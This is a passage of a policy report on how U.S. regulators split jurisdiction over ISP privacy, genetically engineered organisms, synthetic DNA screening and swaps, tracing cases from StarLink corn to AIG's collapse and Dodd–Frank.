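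Privacy advocates had hoped the 2024 reclassification would give the FCC another chance. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), from a privacy group that supported reclassification, called the order's defeat a significant blow and said that the FCC's rules would probably have ended the sale of location data without consent. The FTC can pursue some of those sales under section 5, but only case by case, and it must show deception or substantial injury each time.

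### Whether a broad standard adapts better

These histories are some evidence that Congress should write broad standards and avoid technical categories. The FTC's standard concerns whether consumers are misled or injured, which can happen through any medium. It has covered personal websites, shop tills and hotel networks, and the FTC has since used it in cases about AI products. The FCC's categories describe how companies supplied a service in the 1990s, when one firm usually owned the line and another provided the internet access. Once a single company did both, it no longer fit clearly into either category.

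But the FCC also had a broad provision, which let it "perform any and all acts" necessary to its functions, and that was not enough to uphold its order in *Comcast*. The provision covered only acts that supported the agency's other duties, and Congress had given it no duty that the order would support. Section 5 places an obligation on companies directly, and that difference mattered more than how general the language was.

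The FTC's interpretations have also faced less judicial scrutiny. Large companies challenged nearly every FCC order on broadband in court within months, whereas most of the FTC's interpretations went into settlements that no judge examined closely. Section 5 therefore seems resilient partly because it was rarely tested, much like the Treasury's exchange fund, whose use for other purposes nobody had standing to challenge. When companies did litigate, the FTC won on the meaning of "unfair" in *Wyndham*, then lost over its order in *LabMD* and over its remedy in *AMG Capital*. That is a respectable record for an old phrase, but it rests on few cases.

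Unlike a general standard, a category can also ban a specific practice in advance. Title II would have barred every broadband company from discriminating, and it would have protected websites as well as subscribers. Under section 5, a company that promises to treat all traffic alike and then slows down a competitor's videos has deceived its customers. If it openly announces that it slows them down, there is no deception, and the FTC would have to prove a substantial injury that customers could not avoid by switching provider. The FCC's 2017 repeal relied on disclosure backed by the FTC, which works well against broken promises but much less well against companies that never make them.

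The main legal objection to broad standards is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know what the law forbids before the government punishes them. A hotel chain can't learn from the word "unfair" which software it must install. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, called the case-by-case method a failure and asked for formal guidelines. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time. They mainly criticised the other half of section 5, on unfair methods of competition. That half has no statutory test like the one in 45(n), so their argument has less force against consumer cases. *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, praises the FTC's flexibility but urges the agency to move closer to real common law.

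Courts have long applied vague standards. Negligence law requires drivers and doctors to take reasonable care, and courts work out the details in later cases. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly in *Wyndham*. The comparison is weaker when the FTC announces the details in settlements, which do not bind other firms and which a court may never review. A detailed regulation would give firms better notice, but Congress has made section 5 rulemaking slow, and a list of required security measures would soon be out of date.

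The FTC responded to *LabMD* by putting more detail into its orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer-protection bureau, cited the ruling as one reason for the change. The new orders name particular safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training, and require senior managers to certify compliance. Companies under these orders know much better what they have to do, but other companies still have to work out what the FTC would expect of them from someone else's settlement.

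## Biotechnology, 1974–2026: one technology divided among three agencies

In 1986 the White House divided oversight of genetically engineered foods, plants, animals and microbes among the FDA, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and EPA, each of which would use the laws it already had. This division was deliberate, unlike the FCC and FTC's division of the internet, which resulted from an exemption that Congress wrote for railways. The 1986 arrangement is still in force forty years later. Many products have reached the market under it, but it has also led officials to regulate a salmon's added gene as a drug and to leave a weedkiller-resistant grass unregulated.

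### Guidelines for laboratories with federal money

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1973 some of them wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work in laboratories with safeguards matched to the suspected danger.

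The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. NIH pays for research but does not regulate industry, so the guidelines bound only institutions that took its money. A drug company that funded its own research could choose whether to follow them. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies reported that no existing law, or combination of laws, covered all recombinant DNA research, and it recommended a new one. Congress debated several bills over the next two years but passed none, partly because the accidents people feared had not happened.

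The guidelines worked even less well once scientists wanted to run experiments outdoors. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. A federal judge blocked the trial the next year because NIH had not properly studied the trial's environmental effects. A company with similar plans had no legal duty to consult NIH.

### The 1986 Framework

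A White House working group took up the question in the spring of 1984 and reached almost the opposite conclusion from the 1977 committee. The *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), a notice from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), records that the group found existing laws adequate for the most part, with some extra requirements for microbes. The 1977 committee had wanted a law that covered experiments, whereas the working group was mainly concerned with products, and Congress had regulated foods, drugs and pesticides for decades.

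The working group did not ask Congress for a new statute because existing laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner, and because engineered products had so many uses that no single law seemed able to cover them. The White House also wanted to promote the industry. In a June 1986 statement, it predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force (Reagan Library, 1986).

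According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, the policy also rested on officials' assumption that genetic engineering posed no special danger in itself. They would therefore judge a tomato or a vaccine by its properties, not by how it was made. Which agency regulated a product depended on the product's use and the wording of the agencies' statutes.

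| Agency | Main statute | Statutory hook | What the agency used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) | "Food additive", "drug", "new animal drug" | Foods, medicines and, later, engineered animals |
| USDA | Federal Plant Pest Act (1957), replaced by the Plant Protection Act (2000) | "Plant pest" | Moving engineered plants and growing them outdoors |
| EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (1947) | "Pesticide" | Microbes that kill pests, and insect-killing proteins that crops produce |
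| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | New "chemical substance" | Other microbes that combine DNA from different genera |

The tools that came with these statutes varied in strength. A company needs the FDA's approval before it sells a drug and EPA's before it sells a pesticide. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act it had only to notify EPA before manufacture, and it could go ahead if the agency did not object in time. For food from engineered plants, the FDA announced in 1992 that it would presume most added genes and proteins safe and invite developers to consult it. That consultation is voluntary, though developers have generally taken part. (The same 1938 act covers medical devices, including those that use AI.)

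OSTP promised more than this. It said in its notice that the agencies together should cover "the full range of plants, animals and microorganisms" produced with the new techniques, and that developers would have to show that their products were safe before selling them. But a policy notice cannot give an agency power that its statutes do not grant, and USDA's authority over a plant depended on whether the plant had some connection to a pest.

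### How a soybean became a plant pest

USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) wrote its main rule in 1987. Officials followed three steps to decide whether the rule covered an organism.

1. They asked whether someone had changed the organism by genetic engineering. Ordinary breeding did not count.
2. If so, they looked at the organism that supplied the DNA, the one that received it and the vector, meaning whatever carried the DNA in. The rule applied if any of these was on APHIS's list of plant pests.
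3. If none was, APHIS could still regulate the organism if it had reason to believe that the result was itself a plant pest.

A developer whose plant met this test needed APHIS's permission to move it or grow it outdoors. To sell it freely, the developer had to petition for "nonregulated status" and show that the plant was unlikely to be a pest.

The second step covered nearly all the early crops because of how scientists made them. *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium, causes tumours in plants by inserting its DNA into their cells. Scientists removed the tumour-causing genes and used the bacterium to deliver other genes. Many also used a genetic "on" switch from a virus that infects cauliflowers. Using either technique was enough to bring a soybean under the rule, even though it didn't turn the soybean into a pest. In practice, APHIS was regulating the method, although its policy assumed that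 the method did not matter.

USDA's rule therefore covered new plants only as long as developers kept using those tools. A gene gun shoots metal particles coated with DNA into plant cells, without using a bacterium. Scotts Miracle-Gro used one, along with DNA from other plants, to make a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. In July 2011 USDA confirmed that the grass fell outside its rule. An earlier Scotts grass, a creeping bentgrass with the same tolerance, contained plant-pest DNA, so APHIS had regulated it. The bentgrass escaped from trial fields in Oregon, and Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007. The bluegrass could spread too, but Scotts needed no federal permit to plant it.

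In 2013 a small group in California raised about $484,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to make a plant that glowed in the dark, and promised seeds to thousands of backers. They planned to make those seeds with a gene gun, which kept the plant outside USDA's rule. The plant was not a food or a pesticide either, so no other agency had an obvious claim to regulate it. The backers never got their seeds, but only because the project failed for technical reasons.

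Gene editing went further because it can change an organism without leaving foreign DNA behind. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Penn State, used the editing tool CRISPR to delete a few letters of DNA from a white button mushroom so that it would brown more slowly. In April 2016, APHIS told him that it would not regulate the mushroom. This decision is easier to defend than the one on bluegrass, because small deletions also arise naturally and a mushroom that browns slowly is unlikely to do harm. APHIS reached the same result for both because its plant-pest test did not measure how much harm either might do.

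The Plant Protection Act of 2000 also lets USDA regulate noxious weeds, an authority that suited the bluegrass better than the one over plant pests. APHIS proposed in 2008 to use it for engineered plants but never completed the rule, and in 2011 it refused a petition to list the bluegrass as a noxious weed. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit confirmed that the plant-pest authority was narrow. It held that once APHIS had found a glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa not to be a plant pest, the agency had no power to keep regulating the crop. Organic farmers feared cross-pollination and heavier herbicide use, but those were not plant-pest harms.

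### The salmon as a drug

For animals, the government relied on the FDA's definition of a drug, which includes articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" of people or other animals. AquaBounty, a small company, had given Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species and a genetic switch from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish. The salmon reached market size in roughly half the usual time. In guidance from 2009, the FDA reasoned that the added DNA was a "new animal drug" because it was intended to change how the animal's body worked. Under this reasoning, the salmon and all their descendants were animals that had received the drug.

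This reading gave the FDA a strong tool, since nobody may sell a new animal drug without approval. But the statutory test suits medicines. The FDA had to decide whether the DNA was safe for the fish, whether the fish was safe to eat, and whether the "drug" was effective, meaning that the salmon grew faster. Most opponents worried about what would happen to wild salmon if the fish escaped, which the drug provisions hardly address.

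AquaBounty first approached the FDA about its salmon in 1995 and won approval in November 2015. Congress then used a spending law to keep the salmon off the market until the FDA settled how to label it, and the FDA did not lift its import ban until March 2019. American customers could first buy the fish in 2021. Some of the delay came from politics rather than the statute, but AquaBounty had to stay in business for about 25 years before it could sell the salmon in the United States.

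Fishing and environmental groups sued the FDA in 2016. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled in 2019 that the definition of a drug covered the inserted DNA. In 2020 he held that the FDA had nevertheless broken environmental law. The agency had relied on escape being unlikely, because AquaBounty would raise sterile females in tanks on land, but had not properly examined what would happen if fish escaped and established themselves. Chhabria sent the analysis back to the FDA and left the approval in force. AquaBounty still failed commercially, and in December 2024 it said it would stop farming fish.

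A broad definition gives the FDA a choice about whether to act, and the agency has not always used the power it claims. In 2003 it declined to regulate the GloFish, a fluorescent aquarium fish that fits the same definition, saying that nobody eats it and that there was no sign it threatened the environment. When opponents sued, a judge ruled in 2006 that the court could not review a decision not to enforce the law.

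### StarLink and the line between feed and food

StarLink corn produced its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C, and all three agencies had a part in regulating it. APHIS decided in 1998 that the corn posed no plant-pest risk, which ended its involvement. EPA regulated the protein as a pesticide. Cry9C broke down slowly in digestion and survived heat, as many food allergens do. Nobody could show that it was safe for people, so EPA approved the corn that year only for animal feed and industrial use.

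In granting that approval, EPA assumed that farmers and grain dealers could keep one kind of corn apart from all the rest. Corn pollen blows between fields, and grain elevators pool the harvests of many farms. EPA's restriction bound the company, later Aventis CropScience, which was supposed to pass it on to farmers through signed agreements. Some farmers later said that no one had told them about the restriction. The FDA was responsible for keeping unapproved pesticide residues out of food, but it was not testing for this one.

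In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory it hired had found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. Companies eventually recalled about 300 food products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than one per cent of the country's corn land. Aventis gave up its registration and later agreed, with other companies, to pay farmers $110 million. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that Cry9C had caused them, though EPA's scientific advisers thought the test could not rule out the protein as the cause.

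Each agency had acted defensibly under its own statute, but none was responsible for the corn between the farm gate and the food factory, the one place where EPA's condition could fail. EPA corrected the mistake without new legislation by announcing in 2001 that it would no longer approve a crop for animal feed unless the crop was also fit for people to eat.

### The 2020 rule and its defeat

By 2017 the government accepted that the system needed work. *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products*, the Framework update that the White House finished that January, maintained that the rules protected health and the environment effectively but conceded that the public and smaller companies had trouble following them. A National Academies committee reported the same year that the number and variety of new products could overwhelm the agencies within five to ten years. It also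 warned that the statutes might leave gaps, including for engineered organisms sold directly to consumers.

USDA tried to fix its part of the system with a new rule, which it finalized in May 2020 after nearly 15 years of proposals, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). Until then, USDA's APHIS had assessed each insertion of DNA separately, even when it had already reviewed an almost identical one, as Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* explains. The new rule based review largely on the plant and what its new trait did, rather than on how the plant was made. It also exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could achieve. More than 200 crops went through the new process in four years, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*.

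Farm and environmental groups challenged the rule, and a federal court in California struck it down on December 2, 2024. The judge found that USDA had not adequately justified its exemptions or its decision not to use its noxious-weed power, which it had earlier proposed using. He declined to undo earlier decisions under the rule because the "egg has been scrambled". He objected to USDA's reasoning, so the department could adopt a similar rule with a better justification.

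The ruling brought back the plant-pest test of 1987. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* lists the older procedures the agency restarted between January and March 2025, including "Am I Regulated", in which a developer writes to ask whether the rule covers a plant. Developers lost the exemptions for plants that conventional breeding could produce, which the law firm Beveridge & Diamond calls a cornerstone of the 2020 changes, but they can again argue that no plant pest was involved. The groups that sued had wanted stricter oversight, but the older rule is looser for a plant like the bluegrass.

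APHIS was still deciding petitions one plant at a time in late 2026. In August it deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that killed billions of the trees (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). The tree's extra gene comes from wheat, but its developers inserted it with *Agrobacterium*. They petitioned in 2020 but lost time when they found in 2023 that they had been testing a different line from the one they had described. In November APHIS announced that it had received a petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

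The European Union had the opposite problem with its 2001 directive, which regulates organisms according to how people make them. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that the directive covered gene-edited plants, even those with changes that could occur in nature. Officials could not exempt these plants by reinterpreting the directive, so the EU needed new legislation. *EU passes gene editing regulation* (Davies, 2026) reports that the EU adopted a regulation with streamlined approvals for gene-edited plants in June 2026. The UK Parliament had passed a separate law for England in 2023.

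### Has the Framework worked?

Defenders of the three-agency arrangement can point out that more than nine-tenths of American corn, soybeans and cotton now come from engineered varieties, and that a 2016 National Academies review found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The government achieved this without a new statute and without the years of uncertainty that writing one would have caused. The defenders' favourite example is the Rainbow papaya. Scientists detected a destructive virus on Hawaii's commercial papaya farms in 1992, a Cornell University team used a gene from the virus to breed resistant papayas, and all three agencies had cleared the fruit by 1997.

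The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body that Congress created and one of the Framework's sharpest critics, called the system a patchwork in its 2025 report. NSCEB's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* counts more than 15 federal offices with a role in it and no one with the power to settle disputes between them. Engineered insects could fall under the FDA's power over animal drugs, EPA's over pesticides or APHIS's over plant and animal health. Developers of mosquitoes engineered to spread less disease or have fewer viable offspring spent nearly ten years being passed from one agency to another. EPA took five years to approve similar mosquitoes that developers had modified without biotechnology.

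Experts also told NSCEB that the FDA had only nine people working on the food safety of engineered plants and microbes, and that EPA had only six reviewing certain commercial microbes. NSCEB wants Congress to amend the statutes, state which agency handles which product, exempt familiar products and create an office to resolve overlaps. It also says the end of Chevron deference has made it riskier for agencies to rely on laws that never mention biotechnology.

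NSCEB is concerned with American competitiveness, so it mostly counts products that arrived late. Products that nobody reviewed are harder to count, and they also weaken the defenders' case. The scarcity of documented harms is good evidence that engineered corn is safe to eat, since hundreds of millions of people have eaten it for decades. It is weaker evidence about ecological effects, because APHIS has no general duty to monitor a plant after releasing it. The best-documented losses have been economic. In addition to the StarLink case, an unapproved engineered rice turned up in the commercial supply in 2006, foreign buyers rejected American rice, and the developer, Bayer, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million.

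The Framework has worked best for crops that resembled earlier ones and had a clear regulator, and worst for products that two agencies could claim, like the mosquitoes, or that none could, like the glowing plant. Congress has not acted on either problem. The Framework's last update was in 2017, and the agencies missed their own December 2024 target for another, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In policy options published in February, NSCEB (2026) repeated that the agencies had done much of what they could and that further progress needed clear direction from Congress. *Creating Clear Regulatory Pathways for Biotechnology* (2026), from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, reports that former officials who met in Washington in January broadly agreed on the need for clearer pathways but put more weight on leadership and follow-through within the agencies.

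### DNA by mail order

The 1986 division assigned responsibility by a product's use, so it gave little guidance on materials whose use the seller may not know, such as synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them and mail it back, usually for ordinary research. But someone could also order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them. Federal "select agent" rules control who may hold listed pathogens and DNA that can produce certain viruses by itself, but they do not require companies to screen orders for shorter fragments.

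The government addressed this oversight gap with voluntary guidance. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how officials issued the guidance in 2010, the industry turned it into its own standards, and officials revised it in 2023. Companies that followed it compared orders with the sequences of known pathogens and checked who the customer was. Others skipped these checks and saved the cost. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

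In April 2024, the Biden White House released a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that campaigns for mandatory screening.

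The new policy has more force than the old one, which relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. It takes full effect in October 2027.

- **Orders:** suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- **Customers:** suppliers must confirm who is buying, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of those that qualify, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.
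- **Machines:** new benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified system has not cleared.
- **Penalties:** a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

None of this binds a laboratory that takes no federal money, the same limit the NIH guidelines had in 1976. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may find it easier to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*, Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that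 older benchtop machines remain in use, and that there are ways to make a dangerous pathogen without ordering DNA at all. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part.

A later president can also withdraw the policy, as happened to the previous policy. In June 2026 researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds rare bipartisan agreement on screening but still lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles. Bipartisan bills were pending in the House and the Senate in November 2026. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one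 law covering every supplier, with the Commerce Department writing binding rules within a year of enactment.

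## Finance, 1998–2026: swaps, digital assets and a council for systemic risk

In 1998 a small American agency asked whether its old statute should cover a large new market in financial contracts called swaps. Other regulators objected, and in 2000 Congress removed most of the market from the agency's jurisdiction. In 2008 the government had to rescue an insurer that had sold tens of billions of dollars of these contracts. Congress then divided the market between two agencies and created a council to look for risks that no single regulator would see. A similar argument about jurisdiction began in 2017 over digital tokens.

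### Swaps and credit default swaps

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of corn or an interest rate. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a rate that changes every year and fears the rate will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 per cent a year on that sum, and the bank agrees to pay the company the changing rate on it.

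If the rate rises to 7 per cent, the company owes its lender $700,000, receives $700,000 from the bank and pays the bank $500,000. If the rate falls to 3 per cent, the company owes $300,000, receives $300,000 and still pays $500,000. Either way, the loan costs the company $500,000 a year. The company and the bank never exchange the $10 million, called the notional amount, and use it only to calculate the payments.

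A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. An investor who holds $10 million of bonds might pay a seller 1 per cent a year, or $100,000, for protection. If the borrower defaults and the bonds are then worth $4 million, the seller pays the investor $6 million. Unlike someone who insures a house, the buyer need not own the bonds, so any number of people can bet on the same default.

Many of these contracts also require the seller to hand over cash as collateral when a default looks more likely. If new buyers have to pay 3 per cent for the same protection, an investor who pays 1 per cent saves $200,000 a year. With five years left, the seller might have to post nearly $1 million even though nobody has defaulted. A firm that has sold thousands of these contracts can run out of cash before it pays any claims.

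### The question the CFTC asked in 1998

Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1974 to oversee futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. As Jickling (2003) explains in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, the 1974 statute gave the agency exclusive authority over nearly all futures, whatever they were based on, and required people to trade them on a regulated exchange. In the 1980s, banks and securities firms began selling swaps "over the counter", meaning directly to each customer and not on an exchange. Swaps did much the same job as futures, but the CFTC did not move to regulate them, and bank regulators may have welcomed the income they brought banks.

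This left a risk that a court would decide a swap was really a future. The contract would then be illegal because it had not been traded on an exchange, and the losing party could refuse to pay. In 1992 Congress let the CFTC exempt contracts from most of its statute, and in January 1993 the agency exempted swaps on certain conditions. Only institutions and wealthy people could use them, the parties had to negotiate the terms individually, each side's ability to pay had to be a material factor in the deal, and the swaps could not be traded on an exchange-like facility. The CFTC kept its powers over fraud and manipulation.

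In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, asked whether those conditions still suited the market. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was a concept release, which invites comments before an agency proposes anything. It reported that the notional value of interest-rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion, up 154 per cent since the end of 1994, though their market value was only about 3 per cent of that. Its questions included whether dealers should have to register, hold capital or report their trades. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind", that it might also loosen its rules, and that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

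The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced their "grave concerns" the same day, according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, which draws on released government records. Their legal objection was serious. In testimony that year, the SEC argued that the CFTC could impose conditions on swaps only if swaps were futures or commodity options, so even asking whether they were cast doubt on existing contracts. Swaps tied to securities were especially exposed because, if they were futures, the CFTC could not exempt them from the part of its statute that restricted futures on securities.

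But the doubt came from the 1974 statute, and Congress could have removed it by declaring existing swaps valid while letting some agency set capital and reporting rules. The U.S. Treasury instead asked for temporary legislation to restrain the CFTC. In testimony to a House committee in July 1998, Born warned that one such bill would stop her agency from acting even in a market emergency. In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed while holding a huge portfolio of derivatives, and the New York Federal Reserve brought banks together to rescue it. The next month Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new swap rules until the end of March 1999.

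Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* reports that the dispute felt partly like a Washington turf war, and that some officials still thought of the CFTC as a regulator of farm commodities. Two of Born's opponents later softened their position. Arthur Levitt, the former SEC chairman, said that regulators should have considered the implications of the market's growth. Robert Rubin, the former Treasury secretary, said he had favoured closer scrutiny but had not thought it politically feasible.

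### A gap that Congress chose

Born left office in 1999. That November the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, under a new chair, jointly advised Congress to exclude swaps between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's statute. Jickling notes that by 2000 the swap market still met only one of the 1993 exemption's conditions, the one about who could take part. Many contracts had become standardised, and firms had introduced or proposed exchanges and clearing houses for them.

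Congress made the exemption for swaps far broader in December 2000, when it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act as part of a spending bill. The act excluded most financial swaps between large parties from the CFTC's statute. It also stopped the SEC from regulating swaps based on securities, except to pursue fraud and similar abuses.

Congress left this gap knowingly, whereas nobody had planned for the glowing plant or weedkiller-resistant lawn that fell into gaps in the biotechnology framework. An agency had drawn attention to the swaps market, and its fellow regulators had responded, before Congress decided that no agency should set general rules on capital or collateral for it. Legislators did so because the parties were large and could hire their own lawyers, and because the business could easily move to London.

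The market then grew quickly. The Bank for International Settlements put the notional value of all over-the-counter derivatives at $81.4 trillion in June 1999 and $684 trillion in June 2008. Credit default swaps grew faster still, from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to about $58 trillion three years later. These totals overstate the money at risk, because many contracts cancel each other out, but regulators had no complete record of who owed what to whom.

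### AIG and the thrift supervisor

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps on securities built largely from home loans. The subsidiary stopped writing new swaps in December 2005 because it saw lending standards falling, but by then it had $80 billion in obligations, according to Finn (2010) in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*. The parent company guaranteed all of these obligations. AIG set aside no capital for the swaps and posted no collateral when it signed them, since buyers trusted its credit rating.

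State and foreign officials regulated AIG's insurance companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks, supervised the group as a whole because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total. Finn, a regional director at OTS, testified that Congress had designed the agency's power over parent companies to keep the savings bank safe. Financial Products did no business with the bank, and no law required OTS to consider how AIG's failure might affect the rest of the economy.

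The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to explain the crisis, did not accept this defence. Its chapter on AIG, *September 2008*, points out that OTS had sought a wider role. European law required foreign financial groups to have a single home-country supervisor for the whole enterprise, and OTS had assured European officials that it filled that role for AIG. Finn replied that Europe's recognition of OTS in 2007 gave the agency no extra power under American law.

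OTS had the power to examine Financial Products but used it too late. Its examiners took a limited look in July 2007, concluded that the risk was too small to measure and postponed a fuller review for lack of time and staff. A week later Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral. OTS began an in-depth review in September 2008, ten days before AIG asked the Federal Reserve for help. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the Commission that expecting the agency to supervise such a company was "like a gnat on an elephant".

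On September 15, 2008, the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered demands for cash that it could not meet. The next day the New York Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80 per cent. Public commitments eventually passed $180 billion.

Officials at first blamed the disaster on a regulatory gap, saying nobody was watching the whole company. That account changed in March 2009, when the acting head of OTS told a congressional hearing that his agency had been in charge, according to a National Public Radio investigation carried by LAist. Both accounts are partly right. OTS had authority over the group, but its mandate focused on a small savings bank, and it had neither the staff nor the expertise to look much further.

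### How much did unregulated swaps matter?

The Commission split over the answer. Its six Democratic appointees called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". In their view, credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy bad mortgage securities and let speculators place several bets on the same loans. When house prices fell, millions of unseen contracts between large firms added to the panic. In its conclusions on AIG, the majority also found that the deregulation barred state officials from treating the swaps as insurance (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011). Insurance law would have required AIG to hold reserves.

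It is doubtful that the 2000 Act stopped states from regulating credit default swaps as insurance. The Act overrode state laws on gambling and on "bucket shops", where customers bet on prices without buying anything, but it did not mention insurance. In September 2008 New York's insurance department announced that it would regulate some of these swaps as insurance, which suggests that at least one state thought it still could. The department dropped the plan when federal regulation seemed likely.

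Three of the four Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), blamed a worldwide credit bubble and firms that had borrowed heavily to make the same bet on housing in their joint *Dissenting Statement*. They argued that derivatives other than credit derivatives played no meaningful part. They noted that banks also failed in Britain, Germany and Spain, some of them under stricter rules, and that the closely supervised American bank Wachovia suffered a run. But they accepted that poor supervision contributed to AIG's failure, and they wrote that officials rescued the company because they feared its default on credit default swaps would damage other firms.

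The fourth, Wallison (2011), in his own *Dissenting Statement*, blamed government housing policy for encouraging risky loans. He wrote that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and that the Commission found no significant losses at other firms from Lehman Brothers' failure to honour its derivatives. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research centre, attributes AIG's losses about equally to the swaps and to mortgage investments that were not derivatives. Many of those investments came from a programme in which AIG's insurers lent out securities for cash and bought mortgage bonds with it. State regulators had approved the programme's agreements, so AIG's second large drain on cash began in the regulated part of the group.

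The dissenters are convincing on the main cause. Lenders would have made the bad loans, and banks would have lost money on them, with or without swaps. Wallison's point about AIG is weaker. The government paid the firms on the other side of AIG's swaps in full, so nobody saw what an AIG default would have done to them.

It is also hard to know whether the CFTC would have prevented any of this. Credit default swaps were new in 1998, Born's release mostly concerned other products, and the agency had asked questions without proposing rules. But because of the 2000 Act, no federal official in 2005 had the job of asking why a firm with $80 billion of these swaps had set aside nothing to cover them. Even the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought missing powers explained only part of the crisis. It found that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to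 use it", and gave the Federal Reserve's failure to set mortgage standards as its prime example.

### What Dodd–Frank assigned

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 reversed the decision of 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* describes the act's derivatives provisions as an attempt to make the swap market resemble the futures exchanges. The act gave the CFTC authority over most swaps, including those on interest rates and currencies, and gave the SEC authority over those based on a single security or a small group of them. It also abolished OTS and divided its work among other bank regulators.

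The main new tool was compulsory clearing for standard swaps. After two parties agree on a trade, a clearing house becomes the buyer to one and the seller to the other. Both sides deposit cash at the start to cover possible losses, and whoever is losing pays in more each day. A firm in AIG's position would have had to pay as its losses grew, long before they reached tens of billions. Dealers must also hold capital, and all swaps must be reported to a central database, including those that businesses use to hedge ordinary risks, which are exempt from clearing.

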